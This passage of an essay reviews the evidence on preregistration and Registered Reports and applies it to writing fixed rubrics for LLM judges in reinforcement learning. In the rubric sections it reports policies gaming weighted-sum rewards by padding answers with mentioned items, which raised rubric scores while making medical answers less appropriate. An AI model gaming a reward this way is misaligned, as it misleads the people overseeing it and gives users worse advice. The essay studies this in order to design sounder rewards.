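The preregistered studies had positive results 69% of the time and the others 68%. The average effect was smaller in the preregistered studies, at 0.29 against 0.36, but chance could easily explain that gap. The clear differences were in sample size. The preregistered studies had a median of 216 participants, compared with 116 in the others, and 55% of them used a power analysis to choose their sample size, compared with 23%. Van den Akker and colleagues concluded that preregistration "did not appear to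 prevent P hacking".

That conclusion is fair, but the data are also compatible with a modest benefit. Converted into percentages, the 99% confidence interval for the preregistered studies' share of positive results runs from about 55% to 79%, so a true reduction of ten points remains possible. The coding may also have hidden a difference. The researchers looked up the results of the registered hypotheses in preregistered studies, but counted nearly every test in the results sections of the other studies because those had no such list. Minor tests produce positive results less often than an article's central test, so this probably lowered the share of positive results in the unregistered studies. Most earlier counts in psychology, which looked only at an article's main or first hypothesis, put that share between 79% and 96%.

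The larger samples could also have hidden a benefit, as in the worked example above. Van den Akker and colleagues adjusted the comparison for sample size and still found no difference, though they call this check crude.

Brodeur and colleagues looked for bunching in far more data, 15,992 test statistics from the 314 economics articles. Among statistics between 1.46 and 2.46, those from preregistered trials were 1.8 percentage points less likely to be significant than those from other trials, with a standard error of 2.7 points, so the true difference could well be zero. They also estimated that a significant result was 1.65 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one if the trial was preregistered, and 1.67 times if it was not.

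Pre-analysis plans were associated with a larger difference. Among the preregistered trials, results from those with a plan were 6 to 14 percentage points less likely to fall on the significant side of the window, depending on the adjustments. Four of the five estimates were statistically significant. The publication ratio was 1.38 with a plan and 2.09 without one.

This is the best evidence that the content of a registration matters more than its date, but it rests on 44 articles with plans and 39 without. Economists who chose to attach a plan may also have been more careful to begin with. Brodeur and colleagues also counted a plan as complete if researchers had uploaded any document describing their analysis, and did not grade its content. If vague plans lowered the average effect, a detailed plan might reduce bias more than the reported figures suggest.

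Two features of the study weaken its evidence against registration alone. First, Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as preregistered if its researchers registered it before it ended, by which time they could have seen much of the data. Only 29 articles met the stricter standard of registering before the trial began, too few for a firm conclusion, though their results also bunched just above 1.96. Second, randomised trials in economics have little bias to remove. By contrast, Brodeur and colleagues had earlier applied the same method to studies that use instrumental variables, a technique for estimating causal effects without an experiment, and found that significant results were 4.72 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones.

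Preregistered articles did report more test results, averaging 59 compared with 48 in the others, which suggests that authors felt some obligation to report the tests they had registered.

### Registrations with nothing in them to break

Bennett and colleagues show that a registration can contain very little. They examined 2,006 papers published in 19 sports science journals in 2024, of which 201 were preregistered. Among the papers that stated a hypothesis, the results fully supported it in 61 of 134 preregistered papers (46%) and 608 of 1,072 others (57%). The abstract rounds these percentages down to 45% and 56%. The results clearly failed to support the hypothesis in 28% of the preregistered papers and 15% of the others.

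Bennett and colleagues call the 11-point gap negligible because Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was only 0.07. This understates the gap, because Cramér's V shrinks when one group is much smaller than the other, and only one in nine of these papers was preregistered. With groups of equal size, the same percentages would give about 0.11, which counts as weak rather than negligible on their scale.

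It is less clear whether preregistration caused the gap. Bennett and colleagues looked up the registrations of those 134 papers and found that 80 contained no hypothesis and 13 contained a different one from the paper's. So in 93 papers (69%), the researchers had not registered the hypothesis they claimed to test. Committing to that hypothesis in advance therefore can't explain those papers' results, though the researchers may have committed to other things, such as an outcome or a sample size.

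Differences in study type may also explain part of the gap. Eight of the 19 journals required registration, but only for clinical trials, so the preregistered group probably contains more trials of treatments than the other group. Those trials may fail to find an effect more often than studies of the relationships that other sports scientists examine.

The mismatched hypotheses don't prove misconduct. Some journals' guidelines ask for a hypothesis, and Bennett and colleagues could not tell whether authors added one to satisfy the journal or to make a finding look like a successful prediction. But the omitted hypotheses are suspicious. Twelve preregistered papers left out a registered hypothesis, and in seven of them the results did not support it.

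### Larger differences in medicine and older psychology

The most striking figures come from heart disease. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All the later trials were registered before publication, while none of the earlier ones were.

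Kaplan and Irvin suggest that the early teams could measure many outcomes and emphasise whichever succeeded. They support this by finding that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant positive result on some other cardiovascular outcome. If the later teams had been free to choose their outcome after seeing the results, about half could have reported a success, close to the rate before 2000.

The timing fits this explanation less well than it first appears. ClinicalTrials.gov opened only in 2000, and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then, so those teams can't have registered there before they began, though they did register before they published. Maziarz adds in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* that the registry did not at first ask for a primary outcome. Registration may still have committed some teams to an outcome before they saw the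 results, but the dates don't establish that it did.

Other things changed as well. The institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the early ones. Its staff may have held teams to their stated outcomes even without a registry. Ordinary heart care also improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. Trials also moved away from outcomes such as artery narrowing, blood pressure or weight, which are easier to improve than survival. By a count from Kaplan and Irvin's tables, such measures accounted for 10 of the 17 early successes but were the primary outcome in only 4 of the 25 later trials. The change in outcomes can't fully explain the drop in successes, because the success rate also fell from about half to 1 in 21 among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events.

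Kaplan and Irvin rule out one alternative explanation for the decline, that later trials compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, because the share using placebos barely changed. They say their data cannot show that registration caused it. Very large trials in general also often fail to show a benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 of them, and only 33 favoured the intervention on the primary outcome.

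*The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (Schäfer and Schwarz, 2019) reported a much larger gap than van den Akker and colleagues did. It compared 93 preregistered studies with 900 unregistered ones drawn at random from psychology journals. The median effect was 0.16 in the preregistered studies and 0.36 in the others, and 64% of the preregistered results were significant, compared with 79% of the others.

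Pick, Takola and colleagues object in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology* that studies finding smaller effects under preregistration include Registered Reports among the preregistered studies. But Schäfer and Schwarz identified only 16 Registered Reports, and without them the average effect in preregistered studies was 0.22, still far below the 0.40 in unregistered ones.

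A more serious problem is that 55% of the preregistered studies were replications. People usually replicate published findings, which tend to be exaggerated, so we would expect a smaller effect the second time even without preregistration. Most preregistered studies also compared separate groups of people, while most of the others measured the same people more than once. Among studies that compared separate groups, the median effect was 0.12 with preregistration and 0.34 without. Among those that measured the same people repeatedly, the medians were 0.31 and 0.38, a much smaller gap. Some of the unregistered articles were also old, the earliest from 1912, but Schäfer and Schwarz found no relationship between an article's age and the size of its effect.

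### The strongest evidence in favour

Decker and Ottaviani (2023) avoid several of these problems in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*. They analysed 4,810 drug trials that had reported exact p-values to ClinicalTrials.gov, and counted a trial as preregistered only if the sponsor had registered it by the day it began. Among the 1,206 trials registered later, primary outcome results that were barely significant were 54% more common than those that narrowly missed significance. The 3,604 preregistered trials showed no statistically significant jump at the threshold for primary outcomes. Secondary outcomes showed no jump in either group, as one would expect if people distort mainly the results that decide a drug's future.

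Preregistered trials were also better run in other ways. For example, 58% had an independent committee monitoring the data, compared with 46% of the others. Decker and Ottaviani therefore adjusted for such features and then compared trials by the same sponsor, and the difference remained.

These registrations rarely included a full analysis plan, so the result appears to contradict Brodeur and colleagues' finding that registration without a plan does little. Timing may explain part of the difference, since Brodeur and colleagues accepted registrations made while a trial was under way. The amount of freedom the registrations left researchers may explain more. A drug trial in this sample reported about two p-values for its primary outcomes, whereas an economics article reported about 51 test results. Naming the primary outcome removes much of a drug company's freedom but little of an economist's.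 The company also has more reason to use whatever freedom remains, because a successful trial can bring a drug to market.

The jump could also have occurred because a sponsor that registers late may already know how the trial turned out, and can decide not to register a failure. If so, registering on time helped by keeping failed trials on record, and did not necessarily change how anyone analysed the data. Decker and Ottaviani acknowledge that their tests cannot separate the two explanations. Their sample is also unusual, since fewer than one in ten eligible trials had reported an exact p-value.

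Other research on registries is also inconsistent. Decker and Ottaviani cite Oostrom (2022), who found that preregistration reduced sponsors' influence on the results of antidepressant and antipsychotic trials, and Fang, Gordon and Humphreys (2015), who found no sign that medical journals' registration requirements had reduced publication bias. Abrams, Libgober and List (2020), in *Research Registries*, called the success of registries outside economics "largely a myth".

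| Study | Measure | Preregistered | Not preregistered | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van den Akker and colleagues | Positive results | 69% | 68% | Different ways of counting results in the two groups |
| | Average effect (r) | 0.29 | 0.36 | Gap within the range of chance |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Publication odds of significant results, relative to others | 1.65 (1.38 with a plan, 2.09 without) | 1.67 | Registration allowed until the trial ended |
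| Bennett and colleagues | Hypotheses fully supported | 46% | 57% | Most registrations lacked the hypothesis |
| Kaplan and Irvin | Trials showing a benefit | 8% | 57% | Much else changed around 2000 |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Significant results | 64% | 79% | Over half of the preregistered studies were replications |
| | Median effect (r) | 0.16 | 0.36 | Same |
| Decker and Ottaviani | Jump at the significance threshold | None detected | 54% | Sponsors may never register failed trials |

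### Who registers, and what they choose to test

In all of these studies, the researchers who preregistered differed from those who didn't. Many chose to preregister, and people who make that choice are probably more careful than average and would have p-hacked less anyway, so a simple comparison probably overstates the effect of preregistration. The mix of journals also differed. In Brodeur and colleagues' data, 54% of the test results from preregistered trials appeared in the five most prestigious economics journals, compared with 20% of the rest. Statistical adjustment can account for recorded differences. Comparing trials by the same sponsor, as Decker and Ottaviani did, can also account for unrecorded differences between sponsors, but a company might still preregister the trials it intends to run carefully and register the others late.

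A lower share of positive results can also mean that researchers tested riskier ideas. Suppose two groups never p-hack, and each has 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. If 80% of the first group's hypotheses are true, the formula above gives 65% positive results. If only 60% of the second group's hypotheses are true, it gives 50%. This 15-point gap, which involves no bias, is as large as the one Schäfer and Schwarz found. Preregistration might even encourage riskier hypotheses, because a researcher with a credible plan has less to fear from a negative result.

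Among these confounds, careful researchers and risky hypotheses make preregistration look more effective than it is, while larger samples make it look less effective. It is therefore hard to interpret either a large difference or no difference in positive results between preregistered and other studies. Measures of bunching avoid some of these problems, which is a reason to give more weight to the studies by Brodeur and colleagues and by Decker and Ottaviani than to the others.

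Maziarz quotes another reply to the disappointing results, Lakens's argument that it is too early for an adequate test of preregistration while many preregistrations are vague or incomplete and departures from them are common. Lakens is right that we learn little about what a precise plan would achieve from a study of vague ones. But a reader who sees the word "preregistered" in an article is usually relying on a registration of the existing kind, so the average result is the relevant one. It justifies only a little extra confidence until somebody has read the registration.

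Maziarz doubts that even a perfect plan would be enough. Results often depend on small design choices, so researchers can register whichever design they expect to produce a novel, publishable finding. He calls this "pre-hacking". How often it happens is hard to say, and none of the comparisons above would reliably detect it.

### What to expect from a dated but loose rubric

These findings suggest that time-stamping a loose rubric should change little in AI training. The case for this is stronger than in science, where researchers who register a vague plan may behave better because they know someone may check it. An AI judge receives the same text whether or not the developer registered it. If the only criterion is that an answer be "helpful and clear", the judge still has to interpret those words for each answer, and the policy learns from those interpretations. In Tapwal and colleagues'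 experiment, judges with four fixed criteria reversed their verdicts almost as often as judges with none.

The time stamp can help only by changing what the developer does. It can discourage a team from rewording the rubric after a disappointing run, or from leaving that run out of the report. The drug trials suggest that this helps most when a lot depends on the result and the record specifies which result will count. Even with loose criteria, a team could get some of the same protection by also registering the number of training runs and which score it will report. That would make the report more trustworthy, but it wouldn't make the training signal more precise.

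AI developers can test this prediction more cleanly than scientists can. Decker and Ottaviani note that nobody can randomly assign drug trials to preregister, but a developer can start many training runs from the same model and randomly assign each a loose or detailed rubric. Half of the teams in each group would have to fix their rubric before seeing any answers, and the other half could revise it. Outside evaluators would then compare the trained models without knowing which run is which. If fixing a loose rubric early improved the models as much as fixing a detailed one, the prediction would be wrong.

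## Writing criteria precise enough to bind the judge

A developer who writes a loose rubric has committed to very little, like the economists in Brodeur and colleagues' data who registered without an analysis plan. To commit to more, the developer must settle choices that people usually leave open. Several studies have counted which choices researchers forget when they write plans.

### What makes a plan restrictive

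A plan restricts whoever follows it if it is specific, exhaustive and exclusive. A specific plan has only one reading, an exhaustive plan covers every choice that could change the result, and an exclusive plan rules out additions, such as a second outcome the researcher brings in later. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2020) uses much the same criteria, but calls a plan "precise" if it has one reading and "exhaustive" if it rules out departures.

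Their example of a plan that falls short is "we will use the Rosenberg self-esteem scale". That questionnaire has ten items, and the plan lets a researcher drop some of them or combine the answers in whichever way gives the best result. A specific plan would name the items and the formula for combining the answers. An exhaustive one would also cover how to handle skipped items, and an exclusive one would rule out any other measure of self-esteem as the outcome.

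Ofosu and Posner (2021), in *Pre-Analysis Plans*, used a thought experiment from the economist Benjamin Olken to check whether a plan could be read in only one way. A plan passes if two programmers, each working from it, could prepare the main variables from the data without asking any questions and get the same answer.

### What researchers leave open

Bakker and colleagues compared two registration forms on the Open Science Framework, a website where researchers post plans and data. One form asked for little more than a free-form summary, and the other had 26 questions with detailed instructions. The team scored 53 free-form and 52 structured registrations on how tightly they restricted 29 choices a researcher could make. Each choice scored 0 if the registration left it entirely open, 1 if it was partly settled, 2 if it was settled, and 3 if the registration also ruled out alternatives.

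The median average score was 0.57 for free-form registrations and 0.81 for structured ones. A structured registration picked at random would outscore a free-form one about three times in four, but the best of the 105 registrations averaged only 1.47.

| Choice | Left entirely open, free-form | Left entirely open, structured |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a significant result | 85% | 2% |
| How to handle missing data | 81% | 29% |
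| How to handle outliers | 85% | 58% |
| What to do if the test's assumptions fail | 96% | 85% |
| Whether another primary outcome may replace the planned one | 100% | 100% |

The structured form helped most where it included a direct question. Nearly all researchers gave at least a partial answer to the question about how they would decide that a result was significant, but few mentioned failed assumptions, which the form didn't cover. Nobody using either form promised not to switch to another outcome. Bakker and colleagues point out that outcome switching is common in registered clinical trials, although researchers may think that registering one outcome already implies a promise not to switch.

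The wording was often unclear too. Two people reading the same registration agreed on the number of hypotheses in it only 14% of the time.

The researchers in this study chose their own form. Those who used the structured one were competing for $1,000 prizes, and staff checked their entries for completeness, so the form's questions may not account for all of the difference. But *Restriction of Researcher Degrees of Freedom Through the Psychological Research Preregistration-Quantitative Template* found that an even more extensive form produced more restrictive registrations than the 26-question one.

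Ofosu and Posner examined 195 pre-analysis plans that economists and political scientists registered between 2011 and 2016.

| What the plan stated clearly | Share of plans |
|---|---|
| Main explanatory variable | 93% |
| Hypotheses | 90% |
| Main outcome | 77% |
| Exact statistical model | 68% |
| How to calculate standard errors | 37% |
| What to do about missing values or dropouts | 25% |
| What to do about outliers | 8% |

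Just over half of the plans were clear on the hypothesis, both main variables and the model. Most didn't include what the researchers would do if something went wrong, so they would have to decide with the data in front of them. The 29% of plans that listed more than 20 hypotheses also left room for choice, because the researchers could report only the ones that succeeded and still say they had predicted them.

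How many preregistrations count as complete depends on how strict the test is. Hahn, Glöckner and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-Sectional Study of the Completeness of Preregistrations by Psychological Authors*, checked 146 preregistrations behind psychology articles published in 2020. They asked only whether each contained a predicted result, the measures, a sample size, exclusion rules, a planned analysis and a time stamp. Even by this lenient test, only 78 (53%) had all six. When they applied the same test to Bakker and colleagues' data, the structured form no longer did better than the free-form one. A detailed form may help more by making researchers say exactly whom they will exclude than by making them mention exclusions at all.

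### Giving each criterion one reading

Olken's test works for rubrics if two judges replace the two programmers. The fever rubric's first criterion was "gives the correct dose of a suitable medicine". If an answer names paracetamol but gives an adult's dose, one judge might pass it for the medicine and another fail it for the dose. The developer can avoid this by splitting the criterion in two and stating what counts as evidence for each part.

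| Loose criterion | Tighter version | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct dose of a suitable medicine | Names a fever medicine suitable for the child's age | The quoted name |
| | Gives a dose that matches the dosing table for the child's age or weight | The quoted dose, checked against a table in the judge's prompt |
| Explains when to seek emergency care | Names at least two of the listed danger signs and says to get emergency care if either appears | The quoted sentences |
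| Is brief | Has no more than 200 words | A program's word count |

Splitting a criterion can give partial credit to a dangerous answer. If the developer divides the five points into two for the medicine and three for the dose, an answer that names paracetamol but recommends a dangerous amount earns two points. The rubric should therefore award the five points only when the answer meets both parts.

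Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, built a scoring system around fixed criteria and checkable evidence:

1. A language model turns a human-written rubric into a checklist with rules for evidence. The system then locks the checklist and records a digital fingerprint that would reveal any edit.
2. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites the passages that support its mark. Where possible, a program checks the citations against the text.
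3. A formula fitted to 200 human-scored examples converts the marks into a score on the human scale.

Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human graders on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On student essays, GPT-4o reached 0.71 with this system and 0.44 when it just read the rubric and gave a score. Some of that gain came from the third step, which the simpler method lacked, but they report that this step alone does not explain the gain. When the smallest judge scored summaries, however, an ordinary checklist reached 0.26 and the system only 0.21.

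Weaker evidence suggests that wording by itself sways judges. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a program could predict judges' verdicts better than chance from the text of the criteria alone. The paper links this to ambiguous criteria, but some criteria are harder to meet than others, which would also make verdicts predictable.

### When easy points make up for a missing critical one

A rubric can have clear criteria and still rank answers badly. The rambling answer to the parent scored 10/15 because it gave the right dose and explained when to seek emergency care. Suppose a second answer gives the right dose, warns against aspirin and is brief, but never mentions emergency care. It also scores 10/15 (5 + 3 + 2).

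Here, points for easy criteria compensate for a missed critical one. A developer who thinks the second answer is much worse has to build that into the rule for combining the criteria.

| Rule | Rambling answer with emergency advice | Brief answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Weighted sum, but zero without emergency advice | 0.67 | 0 |
| Dose and emergency advice earn points only together | 0.67 | 0.33 |
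| Dose and aspirin warning earn points only together | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The second rule, a gate, separates the answers most clearly. The last two rules both group criteria but rank the answers in opposite orders. Grouping the dose with the aspirin warning lets an answer omit the emergency advice and make up the five points on other criteria, even though the grouping seems sensible because both concern medicines.

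*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a gate of this kind. Its judge scores each criterion from 0 to 1, and the whole reward becomes zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria are only partly met. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, instead record which criteria depend on others, so that an answer gets less credit for a detail if it fails the requirement that the detail depends on. Their method is more flexible, but someone has to identify the dependencies.

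### The same criteria, combined differently

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested how much the combining rule matters by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions with roughly 30 criteria each. The central comparison kept the questions, criteria and training algorithm the same and changed only how the judge's assessment of the criteria became a reward. The study trained each version three times.

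A different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then graded the results on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. The coverage score uses detailed criteria written for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. The appropriateness score uses physicians' consensus criteria that the training never used, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text.

| How training combined the criteria | Appropriateness | Coverage |
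|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Groups rewritten as "protocol-level" criteria | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shortening the answers did not, since a version with half the length limit produced 42% less text and still scored only 27.1 for appropriateness.

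The last version in the table rewrites each group of criteria as a single description with a failure clause. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, this reduced 32 criteria to four: recognising the emergency, the possible causes, the expected tests, and clear communication. An answer fails the emergency criterion if it presents the situation as non-urgent, whatever else it contains. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the policy trained on the rewritten groups met both of the physicians' criteria for the case in 5,277 characters, while the policy trained on the weighted sum used 10,890 characters and met neither.

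Tripling the weight of critical criteria probably failed because a policy could still earn most of the points from the other criteria. Only 13.5% of the criteria were critical. If all had started with equal weights, the critical ones would have made up about 38% of the total weight after the change, which also removed the weight from formatting and duplicate criteria.

The researchers also measured these incentives before any training, by editing the untrained model's answers and scoring them again. With the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. All-or-nothing groups removed the gain from naming an item, but deleting the key recommendation still lowered the score by only 0.8 points with the original wording and 2.2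 with the rewritten groups. Many of the untrained model's answers had probably failed the relevant group already, so they had no points to lose. All-or-nothing grouping therefore does not guarantee that the critical advice is decisive.

The results for the overall mark complicate the case for fixing every step in advance. The judge had the same criteria but no fixed rule for combining them, yet the policy trained on its marks did as well as the one trained on the rewritten groups. With a model twice the size, the policy trained on the overall mark scored 47.6 for appropriateness, against 45.8 for the rewritten groups and 29.5 for the weighted sum. A bad rule applied consistently can be worse than leaving the judge some discretion. But discretion has risks that this experiment did not test, such as the label-driven reversals in Tapwal and colleagues' study.

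No combining rule in the table brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. Points still add up across groups, so extra material still raises the score, and even the policy trained on rewritten groups wrote answers three times as long as the untrained model's. The results also varied by subject on a separate test that used the same four general criteria for every subject. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for rewriting them, so wording mattered more there. In creative and practical writing, appropriateness rose by 16 points even with a weighted sum. The science rubrics were much shorter than the others, so it is hard to tell whether the subject or the rubric caused the difference.

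### Fixing the rest of the scoring

Weights do not always have the effect a developer intends. Suppose the judge scores each fever criterion from 0 to 1, and gives emergency advice 0.6 when it is present and 0.4 when it is missing. For the aspirin warning, it gives 0.9 and 0.1. Adding the emergency advice then raises the total by 5 × 0.2, or 1 point, while the aspirin warning raises it by 3 × 0.8, or 2.4 points. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes this problem, which can occur even when the judge correctly tells met criteria from unmet ones. Yes-or-no verdicts avoid it but produce many ties.

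The judge's prompt is part of the standard too. According to Hong and colleagues, how a judge interprets the same rubric can change with the wording of the prompt, the order of the criteria, the output format and the underlying model. Chen and colleagues report that safety judges are still sensitive to how a rubric is phrased. The developer should therefore fix the exact prompt and the model version along with the criteria. The judge's prompt in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also specifies that an answer passes a compound criterion only if it meets every part.

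The developer can make a rubric exclusive by telling the judge to award points only for the listed criteria. The judge then has to ignore an unlisted mistake, such as a claim that antibiotics cure every fever. One solution is to let the judge flag serious problems for a person to review, while leaving the score unchanged.

The plan also needs a rule for unreadable outputs, which are similar to the missing data that three quarters of the plans Ofosu and Posner studied ignored. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* gives zero to answers that loop or mix languages. The right choice is less clear when the answer is readable but the judge's reply is not. Giving zero punishes the policy for the judge's failure, but skipping the answer could let the policy avoid bad scores by writing things the judge can't process. A reasonable default is to retry the judge a fixed number of times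 and then give zero, as long as the developer chooses this rule beforehand and reports how often the rule is used.

The same choice affects the final evaluation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared its medical policies only on questions where the grader had returned a usable score for every model, which left 3,140 of 3,671 questions. Dropping the rest is fair if the grading failures were unrelated to the answers. If the grader fails more often on very long answers, dropping those questions removes some of the worst answers from the comparison.

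### The price of precision

In a 2018 survey by Ofosu and Posner, 32% of researchers said a plan typically took them two to four weeks to write, and 26% said it took more than a month. Most thought the time was well spent, and about eight in ten said writing a plan had led them to improve their study.

A developer may need a separate rubric for every prompt. At ten minutes each, 20,000 rubrics would take one person more than 3,300 hours to write, so language models usually write them. This saves time but leaves unchecked errors. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* rewrote its criteria automatically, a program checked that every original criterion belonged to exactly one group, but it did not check whether the new descriptions were medically correct.

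Developers can save effort by writing shared rules once. Some research groups have standard operating procedures, which are default rules for situations that a particular plan does not mention, though only 3% of the plans Ofosu and Posner studied relied on them. Developers could write default rules for how to treat evidence, unreadable outputs and essential criteria, then spend their remaining time on what each prompt requires.

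Precise wording doesn't help with a requirement that nobody wrote down, and rubrics often reward what an answer mentions more than they penalise what it gets wrong. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added one broad criterion to every medical rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With the weighted sum otherwise unchanged, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as it did from grouping the original criteria. The comparison favours the new criterion, because that criterion is almost the same as the physicians' criteria used to measure appropriateness.

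That criterion was also very imprecise. The training judge failed 54% of the untrained model's answers on it, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rechecked a sample of those failures and judged about half of them unwarranted. A developer who insisted that every criterion have only one reading would have left it out and trained a worse policy.

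## Getting the criteria reviewed before any results exist

The medical rubrics in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gave points for mentioning things, and the policy learned to mention a great deal. A doctor who read those rubrics before training might have noticed the problem while it was still easy to fix. Scientists can get this kind of criticism in time through a formal procedure called the Registered Report. Pick and colleagues judge the evidence for Registered Reports to be much clearer than that for preregistration alone, though it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the review.

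### How a Registered Report works

A Registered Report goes through peer review twice, once before the data exist (Stage 1) and once after (Stage 2).

1. The researchers send a journal their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan. They may include data from a small pilot study.
2. Reviewers judge whether the question is worth asking and whether the study could answer it. They can ask for a larger sample, a better control group or a more precise analysis, and the researchers revise the plan.
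3. If the editor approves the revised plan, the journal gives "in-principle acceptance". This is a promise to publish the article whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan and interpret the results responsibly.
4. The researchers register the approved plan and collect the data. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists, they can now make only minor changes, and only with the editor's approval.
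5. The researchers submit the full article. Reviewers check that they followed the plan and that the conclusions fit the evidence. The researchers may add unplanned analyses if they label them. Reviewers may not reject the article because the results are dull or because they have thought of a new objection to the method.

Registration alone provides neither outside criticism nor a promise of publication. *Editorial Perspective*, an article on mental health research, reports that *Cortex*, one of the first journals to offer Registered Reports, rejected 10% of them at Stage 1 and none at Stage 2, compared with about 90% of regular articles. A researcher whose plan has passed Stage 1 therefore has little reason to p-hack to get published. The main drawback is that Stage 1 review usually delays the start of a study by several months.

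### Fewer positive results

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports.

The 96% figure is too high to be an unbiased record, since studies with the usual 80% power would get positive results only about 80% of the time even if every hypothesis were true. The 44% figure can be explained without bias. We would expect it with 90% power and a 5% false positive rate if about 46% of the hypotheses were true.

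Reduced bias may not explain all of the 52-point difference. Researchers may use Registered Reports to test riskier ideas, because the journal will publish the article whatever the results, or to repeat published studies that they doubt. The two groups of articles may also have differed in other ways. O’Mahony (2023) points out in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* that Scheel and colleagues did not match them by journal or topic.

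O'Mahony's own comparison paired each of 170 Registered Reports with two ordinary articles from the same journal and period, with topics and designs as similar as possible. The gap was 27 points, about half the gap that Scheel and colleagues found. Closer matching may partly explain why the gap was smaller, but O'Mahony also counted every hypothesis instead of only the first.

Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied sport and exercise science in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, which is itself a Registered Report. They counted hypotheses both ways.

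| Study | What it counted | Supported in Registered Reports | Supported in ordinary articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | First hypothesis | 44% | 96% |
| O'Mahony | All hypotheses, averaged by article | 35% | 62% |
| Tsai and colleagues | First hypothesis | 70% | 86% |
| | All hypotheses | 54% | 79% |

The difference on first hypotheses in sport science could be due to chance (p = 0.095). Tsai and colleagues found only ten Registered Reports, so one different result would have moved the figure by ten percentage points. Across all hypotheses, the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). But the 41 hypotheses in the Registered Reports came from those ten articles, and hypotheses tested on the same participants tend to succeed or fail together. The sport science results therefore agree with those from psychology but add little support for them.

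Reviewers can approve a vague plan. O'Mahony expected peer review to make hypotheses easier to find, but on average 69% of the hypotheses in a Registered Report were clearly identifiable, compared with 68% in an ordinary article. O'Mahony also cites a later study by Scheel, which found many hypotheses so unclear that it was impossible to tell how the researchers had tested them.

### Do the studies get better?

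Review in advance might also improve a study's design. In the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), Courtney Soderberg and colleagues asked 353 researchers to rate 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparison articles on 19 qualities. Half of the comparison articles had the same lead author as one of the Registered Reports, and the others covered similar topics in the same journals at about the same time. The Center promotes Registered Reports, and several of its staff worked on the study.

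Each rater read one article of each kind, in random order, and judged the question and methods before reading the results. Judging the question and methods first matters because a rater who knows that a study found nothing may think less of its design.

The Registered Reports had higher average ratings on all 19 qualities. The differences were substantial for the rigour of the methods and analysis and for overall quality, but slight and uncertain for novelty and for whether the findings would inspire new research. These ratings give little sign that reviewers steer researchers towards safe and boring studies.

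Comparing articles by the same lead author has the same weakness as Decker and Ottaviani's comparison of trials by the same sponsor, because a researcher may choose the format for whichever project is already best planned. Soderberg and colleagues call their evidence preliminary because nobody assigned studies to the format at random.

### A test in parapsychology

Parapsychologists study alleged psychic abilities such as seeing the future. Most scientists doubt that these abilities exist, which makes the field useful for measuring bias. In most fields, a low share of positive results could reflect either less bias or riskier hypotheses. But if none of the hypotheses are true, the share is the false positive rate, which should be about 5% regardless of how large the samples are or how bold the ideas are. A much higher share suggests p-hacking, selective publication or badly designed experiments,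 unless psychic abilities are real.

The University of Edinburgh's Koestler Parapsychology Unit opened a study registry in 2012. The registry's founders describe how it works in *Lessons from the first two years of operating a study registry* (Watt and Kennedy, 2015). Researchers must say which of their analyses are confirmatory, meaning planned tests of a hypothesis, and must settle every decision that could affect those results. Reviewers then check the plan. Virtually every first submission left something out, often whether a test would look for an effect in one direction or both.

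One plan was to compare groups of people sorted by questionnaire score, but it didn't include the cutoffs between groups. The experimenter could have tried several cutoffs and kept the one that gave the best result. The reviewers asked for the cutoffs before they would accept the plan. Accepted plans go on a public website that only the administrators can edit, and researchers can't change or withdraw a plan once testing has begun.

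In *Study preregistration*, Wiseman and Watt (2026) compared the registry's confirmatory studies with unregistered experiments published in the same nine journals over the same period.

| | Koestler registry | Unregistered |
|---|---|---|
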